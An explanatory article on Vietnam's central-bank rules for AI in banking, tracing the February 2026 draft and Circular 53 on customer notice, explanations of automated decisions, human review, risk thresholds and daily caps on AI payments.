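# Vietnam's rules on telling bank customers about AI: the February 2026 draft and Circular 53

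## Background: the central bank, the AI Law and the path from draft to regulation

In February 2026 the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV), the country's central bank, released a draft circular on the use of artificial intelligence in banking. A circular is a binding regulation issued by a Vietnamese ministry or the SBV. VietnamPlus, the website of the state news agency, reported that the draft would require banks and e-wallet companies to notify customers in advance when they used AI systems to interact with them directly. The SBV issued the final version as Circular 53/2026/TT-NHNN (Circular 53), which took effect on 15 November 2026.

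The duty to tell customers about AI (the notice duty) is part of a wider set of rules that also govern how a bank prepares an AI system for use, how staff supervise it and how far it may move customers' money on its own. A general statute, the Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), underlies the circular and has been in force since 1 March 2026. Much of what looks new in the banking rules comes from that law. So does the main open question about timing, which is the date by which systems already in use must comply.

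### The State Bank of Vietnam and the institutions it supervises

The SBV issues Vietnam's currency, the dong (VND), conducts monetary policy, and licenses and supervises banks and non-bank payment companies. Unlike many central banks, it is a ministry-level government agency, and its governor sits in the government alongside the ministers. That status lets it write binding rules on AI for the firms it licenses and inspects.

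The February draft applied to six groups of institutions, according to an April summary by the international law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Four of them were credit institutions (mainly banks), branches of foreign banks, payment intermediaries (licensed non-bank payment companies such as e-wallet providers) and credit information companies, which collect records on borrowers for lenders to check when considering loan applications. The other two are state-owned. The Vietnam Asset Management Company buys banks' bad debts, and the Deposit Insurance of Vietnam pays depositors, up to a limit, when a bank fails. These two have little everyday contact with the public, so the notice duty matters mainly for banks and e-wallets. VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026), a news report on the final text, names the same two kinds of firm.

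Baker McKenzie's list does not include providers of mobile money, which lets people pay from an account tied to their phone number, without a bank account. In a press release, the State Bank of Vietnam (2026) named these providers among the institutions bound by Circular 77/2025, an earlier regulation on the security of digital banking. If Circular 53 kept the draft's list, a mobile money provider's chatbot would come under the AI Law but not under the banking rules, unless the provider also had a payment intermediary licence.

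Vietnam's banking market is large and mostly electronic. After five years of digital transformation, the total value of cashless payments had reached 28 times gross domestic product, according to *Banking sector takes measures to ensure safety in AI era* in Việt Nam News. The article also described fraud control as a key concern for the next phase. The ratio is so high because it counts money each time it moves, including transfers between businesses, so it reflects the movement of money more than spending. It still gives an idea of how many transactions an automated system could affect.

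### How law, decree and circular rank

Vietnam's parliament, the National Assembly, passes laws. The government issues decrees that set out how a law works in practice, and the prime minister can add decisions on particular points. Ministers and the heads of ministry-level agencies, including the SBV governor, issue circulars, which rank below laws, decrees and decisions. A circular is as binding as a law on the institutions it covers, but the law prevails if the two conflict.

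The AI Law depends heavily on lower-ranking legal texts. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins singled out two, a draft decree guiding the law and a draft prime minister's decision identifying high-risk AI systems. The authorities published both in February 2026, the same month the SBV released its own draft. The SBV was therefore writing detailed rules for banks before the government had settled the general rules that rank above them.

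A circular's low rank also has a practical advantage, because the SBV can change it without going back to the National Assembly, and routinely does so. The State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 11/2026/TT-NHNN decentralization of administrative procedures in credit information* (2026), dated 19 May, also amended several older circulars. The SBV could revise the monetary thresholds in Circular 53 in the same way if they prove too strict or too loose.

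### What the AI Law requires

Vietnam's National Assembly (Quốc hội) passed the AI Law (*Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*), No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. The law covers the research, development, supply and use of AI in every sector, except for activities that serve only defence, security or state cryptography. A company's duties under the law depend on its role and the risk class of the AI system.

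The two roles that matter most for banking are provider and deployer. A provider is an organisation that puts an AI system on the market, or into use, under its own name or brand, whether or not it built the system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its control in its business. A bank that buys a chatbot from a software company and runs it under the bank's own brand appears to meet the definition of a provider, while a bank that uses the same chatbot under the vendor's name is a deployer.

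Article 9 sorts AI systems into three risk classes, and the articles around it attach duties and official checks to each.

| Risk class | Definition | Main duties | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | May cause considerable harm to life, health or lawful rights and interests, to national or public interests, or to national security | Conformity assessment before use; risk management, data governance, records, human oversight, transparency and incident handling | At regular intervals, and when there are signs of a violation |
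| Medium | May confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | Transparency; explanations to the authorities on request | Through reports, sample checks or an independent body's assessment |
| Low | All other systems | Explanations to the authorities if there are signs of a violation or of harm to people's rights | After incidents or complaints, or when safety calls for it |

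The definition of the middle risk class bears directly on the notice duty, because a system falls into that class if people might mistake it for a human being, however minor its task. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours could qualify. A program that sorts internal documents and that customers never use would normally count as low-risk. A system that rejects loan applications could belong in the top class, because it could harm people's lawful interests.

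Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. If a system is medium or high risk, the provider must keep a file that supports the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. Deployers may rely on the provider's classification, but if they modify a system in a way that creates new or greater risks, they must work with the provider to reclassify it. The authorities can order a reclassification if they find errors or dishonest declarations.

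Article 11 contains the transparency duties. When a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design and operate it so that users recognise they are dealing with AI, unless other legislation provides otherwise. Providers must also mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers' duties concern content. They must give clear notice when they publish AI-generated or AI-edited material that could mislead people about real events or persons, and they must label imitations of a real person's face or voice. The National Assembly left the form of notices and labels to the government. Article 7 prohibits concealing any information that the rules require a company to disclose.

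Before Circular 53, the general law already required AI providers to make bank chatbots recognisable as machines. But when a bank buys in a system, the provider may be a software company with no relationship to the customer. The SBV's draft, as summarised by Baker McKenzie, closed this gap by requiring the supervised institution itself to tell customers when they were engaging with AI and by keeping it fully responsible for systems it bought or outsourced. This matters considerably to a customer who wants to complain, because the bank cannot shift responsibility to its supplier.

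Press coverage has cited Article 6.4 of the AI Law as the legal basis for the circular, and the text supports this. It requires the government, ministries and ministry-level agencies to set detailed "requirements on safety, risk management and deployment conditions" for AI in the sectors they manage. The SBV followed this wording closely. According to Thanh Xuân (2026), *AI tự động thanh toán trên 10 triệu đồng/giao dịch*, in the newspaper Thanh Niên, Circular 53 covers safety, risk management and deployment conditions for AI systems in banking. Article 6.4 also requires sector rules to be consistent with the AI Law, so the SBV can add detail and, arguably, further duties, but it cannot release banks from what the law demands.

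It is less clear how the two sets of risk classes fit together. Article 13 requires the prime minister to list high-risk systems for the whole economy. Circular 53 has its own tests for banking, and VnExpress reported that AI systems that make payments or grant credit above certain amounts count as high-risk. A system could meet the SBV's test without appearing on the prime minister's list. The circular's duties would then apply to it, but it is debatable whether it would also need the conformity assessment that the AI Law prescribes for high-risk systems.

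### From draft to regulation

The draft came out around Tết, the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February in 2026 and is a peak season for payments. Vietstock's *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking* (2026) reported on it on 20 February. On 25 February, *Vietnam's central bank to establish rules on AI application in banking activities* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarised the draft as a set of requirements on safety, risk management and customers' rights. The AI Law took effect on 1 March, while the banking rules were still a draft.

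By April lawyers were advising clients on the draft without a firm date for its issue. Baker McKenzie expected the SBV to issue it in 2026 and described the measure as urgent. According to its summary, much of the draft concerned banks' internal operations. Before putting an AI system into use, an institution had to complete a risk-classification file, test the system's information security, prepare an incident plan and define measurable criteria for readiness, such as model accuracy. High-risk systems also needed an impact assessment. Once a system was running, the institution had to monitor it, keep records of its operation and watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real data diverge from the training data. It had to report serious incidents to the SBV within 24 hours of detecting them and file a further report within five working days of resolving them. Its duties to staff included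 training and clear guidance on what a system could and could not do.

The notice duty was one of the easier requirements in the draft to meet. A bank can add a line of text to a chat window in a day, but files, tests and monitoring for every AI system take months and specialised staff. This may help explain why the SBV took until October to finish the circular, although no official gives a reason in the coverage of the drafting.

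On 13 July Governor Phạm Đức Ấn told the banking sector's technology conference in Hanoi that AI use had to go together with risk management. According to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026), he added that the SBV would not trade the safety of systems and data, or customers' trust, for short-term speed. The circular was still unfinished when officials spoke at a seminar on AI and data governance on 5 August, Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026) reported. The SBV now proposed three risk levels for AI in banking, the same number as in the AI Law, according to Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026). The payment rules were also still under discussion, and Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026) described a proposed cap on the transactions that AI could approve. The SBV's Information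 Technology Department was expected to submit the draft to the governor in the third quarter of 2026, according to Việt Nam News.

On 8 October, VnExpress reported that the SBV had just issued Circular 53. The report gave no signing date, so we can say only that the governor's office completed the circular on or shortly before that day. It did give the effective date of 15 November, which Báo Mới's *AI trong ngân hàng phải tuân thủ những quy định gì?* (2026) confirmed on 9 October. Institutions therefore had a little over five weeks before the rules took effect. The circular kept the draft's customer protections. Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026) listed notice of AI, explanations of automated decisions and human review among the new requirements.

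Between 1 March and 15 November, then, the AI Law applied to banks but the SBV's sector rules did not.

### Which deadline applies to systems already in use

Sources differ on whether banks have until 1 September 2027 or 1 March 2027 to bring AI systems they were running before the new rules into compliance. The September date has a firm basis in the AI Law. Article 35 gives health care, education and finance systems that were in operation before the law took effect 18 months to comply, counted from 1 March 2026. Systems in all other sectors have 12 months. The law's list of terms does not define "finance", but the ordinary meaning includes banking.

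The second date comes from Tuoi Tre News, which reported that Circular 53 requires compliance by 1 March 2027. This is also the AI Law's deadline for sectors other than health care, education and finance. The SBV may have given banks less time than the AI Law does, or the newspaper may have mistakenly reported the law's general deadline. VnExpress mentioned no transition period, so the question remains unresolved.

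| When the system went into use | Duties under the AI Law | Duties under Circular 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | By 1 September 2027 | Unresolved: 1 March 2027 according to Tuoi Tre News, 1 September 2027 if the AI Law's period for finance also covers the circular |
| From 1 March to 14 November 2026 | From the start | In force since 15 November 2026; any period of grace is unresolved |
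| Since 15 November 2026 | From the start | From the start |

If the circular does set a March deadline, a bank could object that a lower-ranking text cannot take away time that the National Assembly granted. The objection is strongest for duties that appear in both texts, such as making customers aware that they are dealing with AI. It is weaker for duties that only the circular creates, because Article 35 postpones only obligations "under this Law". A bank might then have until September 2027 to meet some duties for a chatbot and until March to meet others for the same chatbot.

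Existing systems may continue to operate during the grace period, but the authorities can order a bank to suspend or shut down a system that they judge likely to cause serious harm. The AI Law gives no extra time to newer systems, such as a virtual assistant that a bank launched in June 2026. For older systems, a bank that is ready by 1 March 2027 meets the deadline on either reading, while one that plans for September is assuming that the AI Law's longer deadline also covers the circular.

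## What banks and e-wallets must tell customers

The February draft contained seven protections for customers who deal with AI. Press accounts of Circular 53 confirm three of them: notice that the customer is dealing with AI, an explanation of automated decisions, and a review by staff when the customer complains. The other four are unconfirmed: notice of emotion recognition and biometric classification, labels on AI-made content, a ban on exploiting vulnerable customers, and a rule against discriminatory results. News reports on the final text concentrated on payment limits, so the SBV may well have kept these four without the reports mentioning them. A customer who wants to invoke one should check the circular first.

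Journalists and lawyers have paraphrased both the draft and Circular 53, so a difference between two paraphrases is only weak evidence that the SBV changed a rule. VietnamPlus and Baker McKenzie described the draft's customer duties in different words. For Circular 53, Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026) set out the rule on complaints, and Dân trí summarized the notice and explanation duties in one sentence at the top of its report. Báo Mới placed the risk classes in Article 4, but the article numbers for customers' rights are unconfirmed.

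Circular 53 extends the banking rules to mobile money providers and their chatbots. Báo Mới, which gave the circular's date as 30 September 2026, listed these providers among the institutions covered. Baker McKenzie's list for the draft did not include them.

| Duty | February draft | Circular 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | Inform customers before using AI tools such as chatbots, virtual assistants and automated hotlines to communicate with them | Confirmed: notify customers when they interact with AI |
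| Emotion recognition and biometric classification | Notify customers of either use | Unconfirmed |
| AI-made content | Disclose it clearly, including images, audio and video | Unconfirmed, but the AI Law has its own labelling duties |
| Explanation | Explain the key factors behind automated decisions that affect customers' rights | Confirmed: explain automated decisions. The level of detail is unconfirmed |
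| Complaints and human review | Staff must review disputed decisions made on the basis of AI; customers can also request a review | Confirmed for complaints about automated decisions. A separate right to request a review is unconfirmed |
| Exploitation | No use of AI to exploit age, disability or financial hardship in marketing high-risk or unsuitable products | Unconfirmed |
| Discrimination | No unfair, biased or discriminatory results; monitoring of data, models and outputs | Unconfirmed |

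### Notice that the customer is dealing with AI

The draft required banks and payment intermediaries to inform customers before deploying virtual assistants, automated hotlines, chatbots and similar AI tools in customer communications, VietnamPlus reported. The three named tools were examples, so an animated adviser on a branch screen would presumably have needed a notice too. A hotline counted only if AI ran it, which would ordinarily exclude older phone menus that follow a fixed script, where callers press 1 for cards and 2 for loans.

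Baker McKenzie described the same duty as "clear disclosure that the customer is engaging with AI", which suggests a different time for the notice. A bank can inform customers before it deploys a chatbot with one announcement to all of them, perhaps months before a particular customer uses it. It can disclose that a customer *is engaging* with AI only during the conversation or just before it. Dân trí's summary of Circular 53, in which banks notify customers when they interact with AI, is closer to the law firm's version. If the summary reflects the text, the SBV has tied the notice to the conversation, but a journalist may have just shortened a longer sentence.

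The duty applies only when customers interact directly with AI, so it excludes much of the AI used behind an ordinary phone call. If a call-centre employee reads out an answer drafted by AI, the customer is talking to a person, and on the natural reading the bank owes no notice, even if the employee adds nothing to it. The case is harder when a customer starts with an employee and is then switched to a chatbot, because the customer has good reason to think the employee is still there. The AI Law's general test is whether users can recognise that they are dealing with AI, which seems to call for a new notice at the switch. Neither version of the banking rules, as reported, addresses these handovers.

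As reported, the notice only has to tell customers that the assistant is a machine. No account mentions a duty to name the company that built the system, warn that its answers may be wrong or explain what happens to the conversation afterwards. VietnamPlus noted that banks use generative AI, which composes its own answers, for questions about transactions, cards, interest rates and exchange rates, and that this has raised regulatory concerns about accuracy and privacy. The notice addresses those concerns only indirectly, by giving customers a reason to double-check the assistant's answers.

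### Emotion recognition and biometric classification

The draft also required institutions to notify customers if they used AI for emotion recognition or biometric classification, according to VietnamPlus. Emotion recognition means inferring a person's feelings from signs such as tone of voice or facial expression. A call centre might use it to move angry callers up the queue. Biometric classification means sorting people into groups, such as age bands, by features of the face, voice or body. VietnamPlus did not give the draft's definitions of these terms, and Baker McKenzie's summary does not mention this requirement.

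The definitions determine which everyday tools need a notice. The European Union's AI Act has a similar duty and ties both techniques to biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under a definition like that, a program that detects anger in a caller's voice would require a notice, but one that detects it in the wording of a typed complaint would not. The SBV could have defined the techniques differently.

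An ordinary face check compares a face with a stored record to confirm who the person is, whereas classification places the person in a group without needing to identify them. Existing rules already require the account holder's biometrics for online transactions above VND10 million, as VnExpress noted. A customer who holds up a phone for a face check knows that the bank is looking at her face, but she would have no way of noticing if it also used the image to estimate her age for marketing. The draft's rule was aimed at that kind of use.

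Unlike the ordinary notice duty, this duty covered AI that works in the background, even while the customer is talking to a human employee. Tuoi Tre News and VnExpress do not mention it in their reports on Circular 53. If the SBV dropped it, the AI Law's transparency article is unlikely to replace it, because that article's duties concern interaction with AI and AI-made content. Personal data rules might still require the bank to inform the customer or obtain consent, but as a separate obligation with its own conditions.

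### Labels on AI-made images, audio and video

VietnamPlus reported that institutions had to disclose any AI-generated content clearly "to prevent misunderstanding", giving images, audio and video as examples. The quoted phrase may limit the rule to content that could mislead someone. If it only states the rule's purpose, a bank must label all AI-generated content, even an obviously artificial cartoon in an advertisement. A bank's lawyers would probably prefer the narrower reading, which is close to what the AI Law already requires of organisations that publish AI-made content.

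The draft may also have covered text, because VietnamPlus introduced the three media with the word "including". Labelling text would be more awkward for banks, which constantly send customers messages about balances, offers and due dates. If AI writes these messages, a strict reading would require a label on each one, and customers would soon stop reading the labels.

Tuoi Tre News and VnExpress do not mention labelling in their accounts of Circular 53, but the AI Law sets minimum labelling requirements whatever the circular contains. A bank that publishes a video with a clone of its chief executive's voice, for example, must label the imitation. The law also requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks, which help software identify AI-made files but are of little direct use to customers, who cannot see them.

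A voice assistant produces new audio in every call, so both the notice duty and the labelling duty could apply to it. Labelling each sentence would make little sense. One spoken notice at the start of the call should satisfy both duties, though this is an inference.

### Explaining an automated decision

According to Baker McKenzie, the draft required institutions to explain the "key factors behind automated decisions that affect customer rights". Dân trí reported that Circular 53 requires banks to explain automated decisions, but did not mention key factors. The duty to explain has therefore survived, but it is unclear how much detail is required.

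The draft, as summarised, would require a bank to give the key factors behind its decision. This suggests an explanation specific to the customer, for instance that monthly repayments on other loans already take up half of her income. A bank could try to comply with a general statement that its system considers income, existing debts and repayment history, but that statement would be the same for every applicant and would not allow a customer to spot a mistake in her data, such as a debt that she repaid years ago. The word "key" indicates that the bank need not disclose its formula or list every variable.

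Such an explanation is easier to produce for some models than for others. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each characteristic and adds them up, so staff can see where an applicant lost the most points. More complex models combine hundreds of variables in ways nobody can read directly, so banks need a second method to estimate how much each variable contributed. Different methods can give different answers for the same refusal. None of the accounts includes a standard for how accurate explanations must be.

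Refusing a loan seems to affect a customer's "lawful rights and interests", which Baker McKenzie said the draft aims to protect. Nobody has a right to a loan, but an applicant plainly has an interest in a fair assessment. The AI Law's definition of high-risk systems uses the same phrase. If the final text says only "rights", however, a bank could also argue that refusing a loan doesn't affect any.

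The most important uncertainty is whether the bank must offer the explanation unprompted or may wait for the customer to ask. The reported wording allows either reading. Explaining only on request would cost banks much less, but it would be much less useful to customers who do not know that a machine made the decision.

### Complaints and human review

The draft gave customers the right to complain about decisions based on AI and required the bank to assign an employee to review and handle the case, VietnamPlus reported. According to Baker McKenzie, the draft let customers request human review of an AI decision and separately required the complaints process to include reassessment by a person. Under Circular 53, banks must arrange a human review when a customer complains about an automated decision, and the outcome is "the final basis for resolving each complaint", according to Tuoi Tre News.

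These accounts suggest two changes, both to the customer's disadvantage. A customer may now have to file a formal complaint to get a review, where the draft also let her request one. The right may also cover fewer decisions. If a loan officer relied on a computer's score, the decision was made "on the basis of" AI, but on a narrow reading it was not "automated", because a person took the last step. According to Tuoi Tre News, the liability rules cover both decisions made by AI and decisions that AI supported. The SBV evidently knew the difference, which supports the narrow reading of "automated" in the rule on complaints, but only modestly, because the newspaper was paraphrasing in English.

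Under the narrow reading, a bank could avoid the review duty by having an employee click "confirm" on each of the system's refusals. Customers would then lose their right to a proper review because a person had already looked at the case for a few seconds. Treating a decision as automated whenever the employee had no real influence on it would better fit the rule's purpose. The SBV will probably show whether it takes that view only when it inspects banks or handles a dispute.

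"Final basis" most plausibly means that the bank must resolve the complaint according to the human reviewer's findings, not the AI's original output. It is unlikely to mean that the customer can't take the complaint further. A circular ranks below the laws that give people access to the courts, so the SBV could not use one to remove that access.

A useful review depends on the reviewer's powers and information. VnExpress reported that staff who supervise AI systems must have enough authority and competence to override, adjust or suspend a system's decisions. The circular may not apply this standard to staff who handle complaints, but a review could hardly provide a final basis for a decision if the reviewer lacked the power to change the result. The accounts include no deadline for a review and no requirement that the bank choose a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

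### Exploitation and discrimination

The last two protections restrict what a bank may do with AI, regardless of what it tells the customer. Descriptions of the draft include both, but neither Tuoi Tre News nor VnExpress mentions them in connection with Circular 53.

VietnamPlus described a ban on using AI to exploit customers who are vulnerable because of age, disability or money troubles "in order to market high-risk or unsuitable financial products". "High-risk" refers to the product, such as a speculative investment, not to the risk classes for AI systems. A bank would break the rule if it used a model to find customers running out of money before payday and offered them expensive credit they could not repay. Using the same model to offer them a longer repayment period would be allowed under the rule, because that product may suit them.

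Proving a breach would be difficult if the phrase "in order to" requires intention. A marketing model trained to maximise sales may learn that elderly customers accept certain offers more readily, without anyone at the bank deciding to target them. Baker McKenzie's version does not include that phrase or any condition about the type of product. It prohibits deploying AI "in ways that exploit vulnerable customer groups", which would cover this case. The law firm may have shortened a longer provision, so these differences may not reflect the original wording.

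Baker McKenzie reported that institutions could not deploy AI in ways that resulted in unfair, biased or discriminatory outcomes. They had to monitor training data, models and outputs for bias, especially bias related to gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and socio-economic disadvantage. Because the rule covers outcomes, a bank could not defend itself by showing that its model never received information on ethnicity. Other data, such as a home address, may reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity and income.

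The draft, as summarised, did not define a discriminatory outcome, which is hard to do for credit scoring. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 people would repay a loan, and in group B, which is poorer, 600 would. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve only those people, so the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. Approving 700 from each group would mean refusing 100 people in A who would have repaid and lending to 100 in B who would default. The perfect model discriminates if fairness means equal approval rates, but if fairness means treating everyone who would repay equally, that model is fair and the adjusted version is not. The problem is especially difficult for a rule that names socio-economic disadvantage, because lenders have legitimate reasons to consider income.

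Individual customers would also struggle to enforce such a rule. A customer cannot tell from the explanation of one refusal that the bank refuses people from a certain province twice as often as others. Only the bank's own monitoring or an inspection by the SBV could uncover that pattern. Tuoi Tre News reported that the SBV sees model bias as a risk of AI in banking, so the SBV has a reason to look for it even if the final text left out the prohibition.

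### What the notice duty leaves open

Institutions must tell customers when they are interacting with AI. Much of the rest has to be inferred, including the form of the notice. The AI Law does not specify a form, and the accounts of the banking rules add only that the notice must be "clear", in Baker McKenzie's wording. A sentence at the top of the chat window or a spoken sentence at the start of a call would very likely meet that standard, but a small robot icon probably would not. Many companies introduce their chatbot as a *trợ lý ảo* (virtual assistant), and it is arguable whether the name alone is enough. It will inform most customers, but perhaps not those with little experience of such tools, who need the notice most.

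A bank takes a risk if it informs customers about AI only through a general notice in the contract they sign when opening an account, although no official has publicly ruled this out. The AI Law requires that customers be able to recognise when they are dealing with a machine, and a clause accepted two years ago does not help a customer recognise that the voice on the phone today belongs to one. A bank's chatbot also answers people who have no contract with the bank, such as someone comparing loan offers on its website. Tuoi Tre News reported that before AI may make payments on its own, the bank and the customer must sign an agreement that specifies the limits and the period of validity. The published accounts mention no similar requirement for notice, which suggests that the SBV did not intend notice to be a matter of contract. The argument for relying on the contract is weaker. In VietnamPlus'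 version of the draft, institutions inform customers before deploying AI tools, which a notice at account opening could do.

The accounts also describe no right for customers to speak to a person from the start. Human review applies to decisions, and under Circular 53 customers get it by complaining, so someone who merely dislikes talking to a chatbot has no decision to complain about. A bank could apparently announce that its hotline uses AI and leave callers no alternative except hanging up or visiting a branch. The SBV does require that bank staff be able to intervene in AI systems, but that does not entitle a caller to reach a staff member.

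The notice requirement is hardest to apply to AI that customers don't see. Thanh Xuân listed credit scoring, loan appraisal, fraud detection, automated advice and eKYC (the remote verification of a customer's identity) among the uses that banks have expanded. Automated advice clearly requires notice because it involves direct interaction. Fraud detection and credit scoring don't involve direct interaction in the ordinary sense, because the customer exchanges nothing with the system and sees only a failed payment or a refused loan. Most likely, banks need not give advance notice of these systems but must explain any automated decision that affects the customer.

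eKYC falls in between. The customer turns her head and blinks as the app instructs, and AI analyses the images. A bank could maintain that she is using an app and not conversing with an AI system. She could reply that the system gives her instructions and reacts to what she does, which is interaction by any normal standard. Adding a line of text to the screen would cost the bank very little, so the cautious course is to give notice.

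Fraud detection also makes explanations difficult, because a bank that tells a customer exactly why it blocked a transfer also tells fraudsters how to avoid the next block. An explanation such as "the transfer did not match your usual pattern" may be a reasonable compromise. Whether Circular 53 contains an exception for such cases is unconfirmed.

The duties also have a weakness when customers cannot see that AI is being used. A customer can complain about an automated decision only if she suspects there was one. If the bank does not have to give notice of credit scoring and may wait for her to request an explanation, she could receive a refusal letter that never mentions AI and not realise she has any rights under the circular. Requiring the bank to send the explanation with the decision would close this gap, so the timing of the explanation may matter more to borrowers than the wording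 of the chatbot's greeting.

### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a shop owner in Đà Nẵng wants to borrow VND60 million and asks the chatbot on a bank's website about interest rates. The bank launched both its chatbot and its scoring system after 15 November 2026, so it has no grace period. It must tell her that she is dealing with AI. A clause in the bank's standard contract would not reach her, because she is not yet a customer.

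A bank's chatbot asks a customer about her income and recommends a loan. The draft's ban on exploitation would apply if the bank had designed the chatbot to steer people in financial difficulty towards unsuitable credit. The draft would also require a separate notice if the bank analysed her voice for signs of stress during a follow-up call. Each rule applies only if the SBV kept it from the draft.

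She applies through the app, which checks her face and identity card. Telling her that these checks use AI is advisable but not clearly mandatory. A scoring system then assesses her application. The bank probably does not have to tell her this in advance, since the system does not communicate with her. Because the loan is above VND50 million, the system counts as high-risk if it decides such applications by itself, and the bank must then monitor it continuously.

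Suppose the bank uses a simple scorecard out of 100, with a pass mark of 60. She gets 10 out of 30 for her repayment history, 12 out of 30 for her income relative to her debts, and 30 out of 40 for everything else. Her total is 52, so the system refuses the loan, and the duty to explain automated decisions applies. A useful explanation would be that the main reasons were her record of late repayments and the level of her existing debts. Telling her only that she did not meet the bank's criteria would not explain the decision.

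She has never repaid a loan late, so she complains, and the bank must arrange a human review. Running the scorecard again with the same data would still give 52, so the employee needs to check the disputed record. The employee finds that it belongs to another borrower with a similar name. With the error corrected, she receives 28 points for her repayment history and 70 in total, and the application passes. The bank must resolve the complaint based on what the employee found, not on the original score.

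If the reviewer had confirmed the refusal, the applicant could still have gone to court or complained to the authorities under the general law. If she suspected that the bank treats applicants from her area worse than others, her complaint would fall under the draft's rule on discrimination, but she would need figures that only the bank has.

The outcome is less certain if a loan officer signed the refusal after looking at the score. This may be the more common case at present, since a manager at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people there still check loan decisions. In August the SBV was planning to require human oversight of loan approvals, according to Tuoi Tre News, but that would not necessarily help an applicant whom the system had turned down. Under the draft, the shop owner could have demanded a review because the officer had based the decision on AI. Under Circular 53, the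 bank might reply that a person made the decision, and she would then have to show that the officer had merely passed on the system's result.

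## Limits on AI that pays and lends, and who answers for its mistakes

A notice tells a customer that she is dealing with a machine. Circular 53 separately limits what the machine can do with her money, using two groups of figures that are easy to confuse. The thresholds determine which AI systems count as high-risk and need closer supervision. The daily caps limit how much an AI system may pay out for one customer without a person approving the payments.

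### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 4 of the circular, as Báo Mới described it, an AI system is high-risk if it automatically makes payments of more than VND10 million each for individual customers, or more than VND20 million in total in a day. The thresholds for organisations are five times as high. A system that decides loans by itself is high-risk if it handles loans of VND50 million or more.

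| | Individual customer | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk threshold, single payment | More than VND10 million ($380) | More than VND50 million ($1,900) |
| High-risk threshold, payments in one day | More than VND20 million ($760) | More than VND100 million ($3,800) |
| High-risk threshold, automatic loan decision | VND50 million ($1,900) or more | VND50 million ($1,900) or more |
| Daily cap on automatic payments | VND100 million ($3,800) | VND500 million ($19,000) |

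The dollar amounts come from Tuoi Tre News. Its headline puts the threshold at $3,800, but the article's text gives $380 for a single payment by an individual, which is the correct conversion of VND10 million.

Linh San (2026) pointed out in *Từ ngày mai (15/11), có quy định mới áp dụng* that the daily threshold covers systems that make many small payments. If an AI system pays bills of VND8 million, VND7 million and VND6 million for one customer on the same day, none of them exceeds VND10 million, but the third brings the day's total to VND21 million, above the daily threshold. A system that may do this is high-risk. The third payment can still go through, because the total is VND79 million below the daily cap.

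The class applies to the AI system rather than to individual payments. Báo Mới stated that the thresholds do not limit how much customers may transfer themselves in a banking app. For example, they do not affect a customer who sends her sister VND30 million by hand.

A bank has to classify a system before putting it into use, when it cannot yet know how much customers will spend, so the classification must depend on what the system is able and permitted to do. A bank could therefore stay out of the top class by programming its system to ask for the customer's approval before paying more than VND10 million at a time or VND20 million a day for each individual. In the example, the system would then hold the VND6 million bill until she confirmed it. The circular would not require this hold; the bank would have chosen it to avoid the high-risk duties.

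One qualifying type of transaction is enough to make a system high-risk, according to Thanh Xuân. If a bank uses the same system for household bills and for company invoices of VND60 million, the stricter duties presumably apply to the whole system, even when it pays a VND200,000 phone bill. Banks may respond by running separate systems for small and large payments. If the systems are really separate, that would fit the circular's approach of supervising in proportion to risk.

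Systems below the thresholds are not necessarily low-risk. Vietstock reported that in August the SBV planned to let the AI Law and Decree 142/2026 set the line between medium and low risk. Under those rules, a payment assistant that customers could mistake for a person would be at least medium-risk. Vietstock also reported that the SBV's high-risk class was in line with Decision 33/2026, apparently the final version of the prime minister's decision on high-risk systems. If so, the SBV is less likely to class a payment system as high-risk when the general law does not, though only a comparison of the two texts could rule this out.

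### How the daily caps work

Payments that AI carries out automatically may not total more than VND100 million a day for an individual or VND500 million a day for an organisation. They also may not exceed the institution's own internal limit or the limit in its agreement with the customer, so the lowest of the three applies. If the bank's internal limit were VND15 million a day, the customer in the example could have the first two bills paid automatically, but not the third.

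No report mentions a separate cap on a single payment, so an AI system could apparently spend an individual's entire VND100 million in one transfer if the bank's limit and the agreement allowed it.

A limit of VND100 million a day is generous for a household, but the VND500 million limit can be too low for a company. A firm with 60 employees who each earn VND10 million a month has a payroll of VND600 million. If the firm paid everyone on the same day, AI could prepare all 60 transfers, but a person would have to approve at least some of them. Payroll software that follows fixed instructions would normally not count as AI, nor would a standing order for the rent.

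The caps most likely apply at each institution separately, because a bank cannot see what a competitor's AI pays for the same customer. A customer with agreements at two banks could then have up to VND200 million a day paid automatically.

### What changed between August and the final text

In August the SBV was planning a looser limit for payments. Hoàng Minh Tiến, deputy director of its Information Technology Department, said that AI could make payments on its own only within set amounts and that larger payments would need human approval. Tuoi Tre News reported that the amounts were under VND100 million for an individual and VND500 million for a company.

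| | August proposal | Circular 53 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, single payment | From VND10 million (individuals) or VND50 million (organisations) | Above the same amounts |
| High-risk, daily total | None reported | Above VND20 million or VND100 million |
| Limit on automatic payments | Each payment below VND100 million or VND500 million | Day's total no higher than VND100 million or VND500 million, or the internal limit if lower |
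| High-risk, loan decisions | From VND50 million | From VND50 million |
| Upper limit on automatic loan decisions | Below VND200 million at people's credit funds, below VND400 million elsewhere | None reported |

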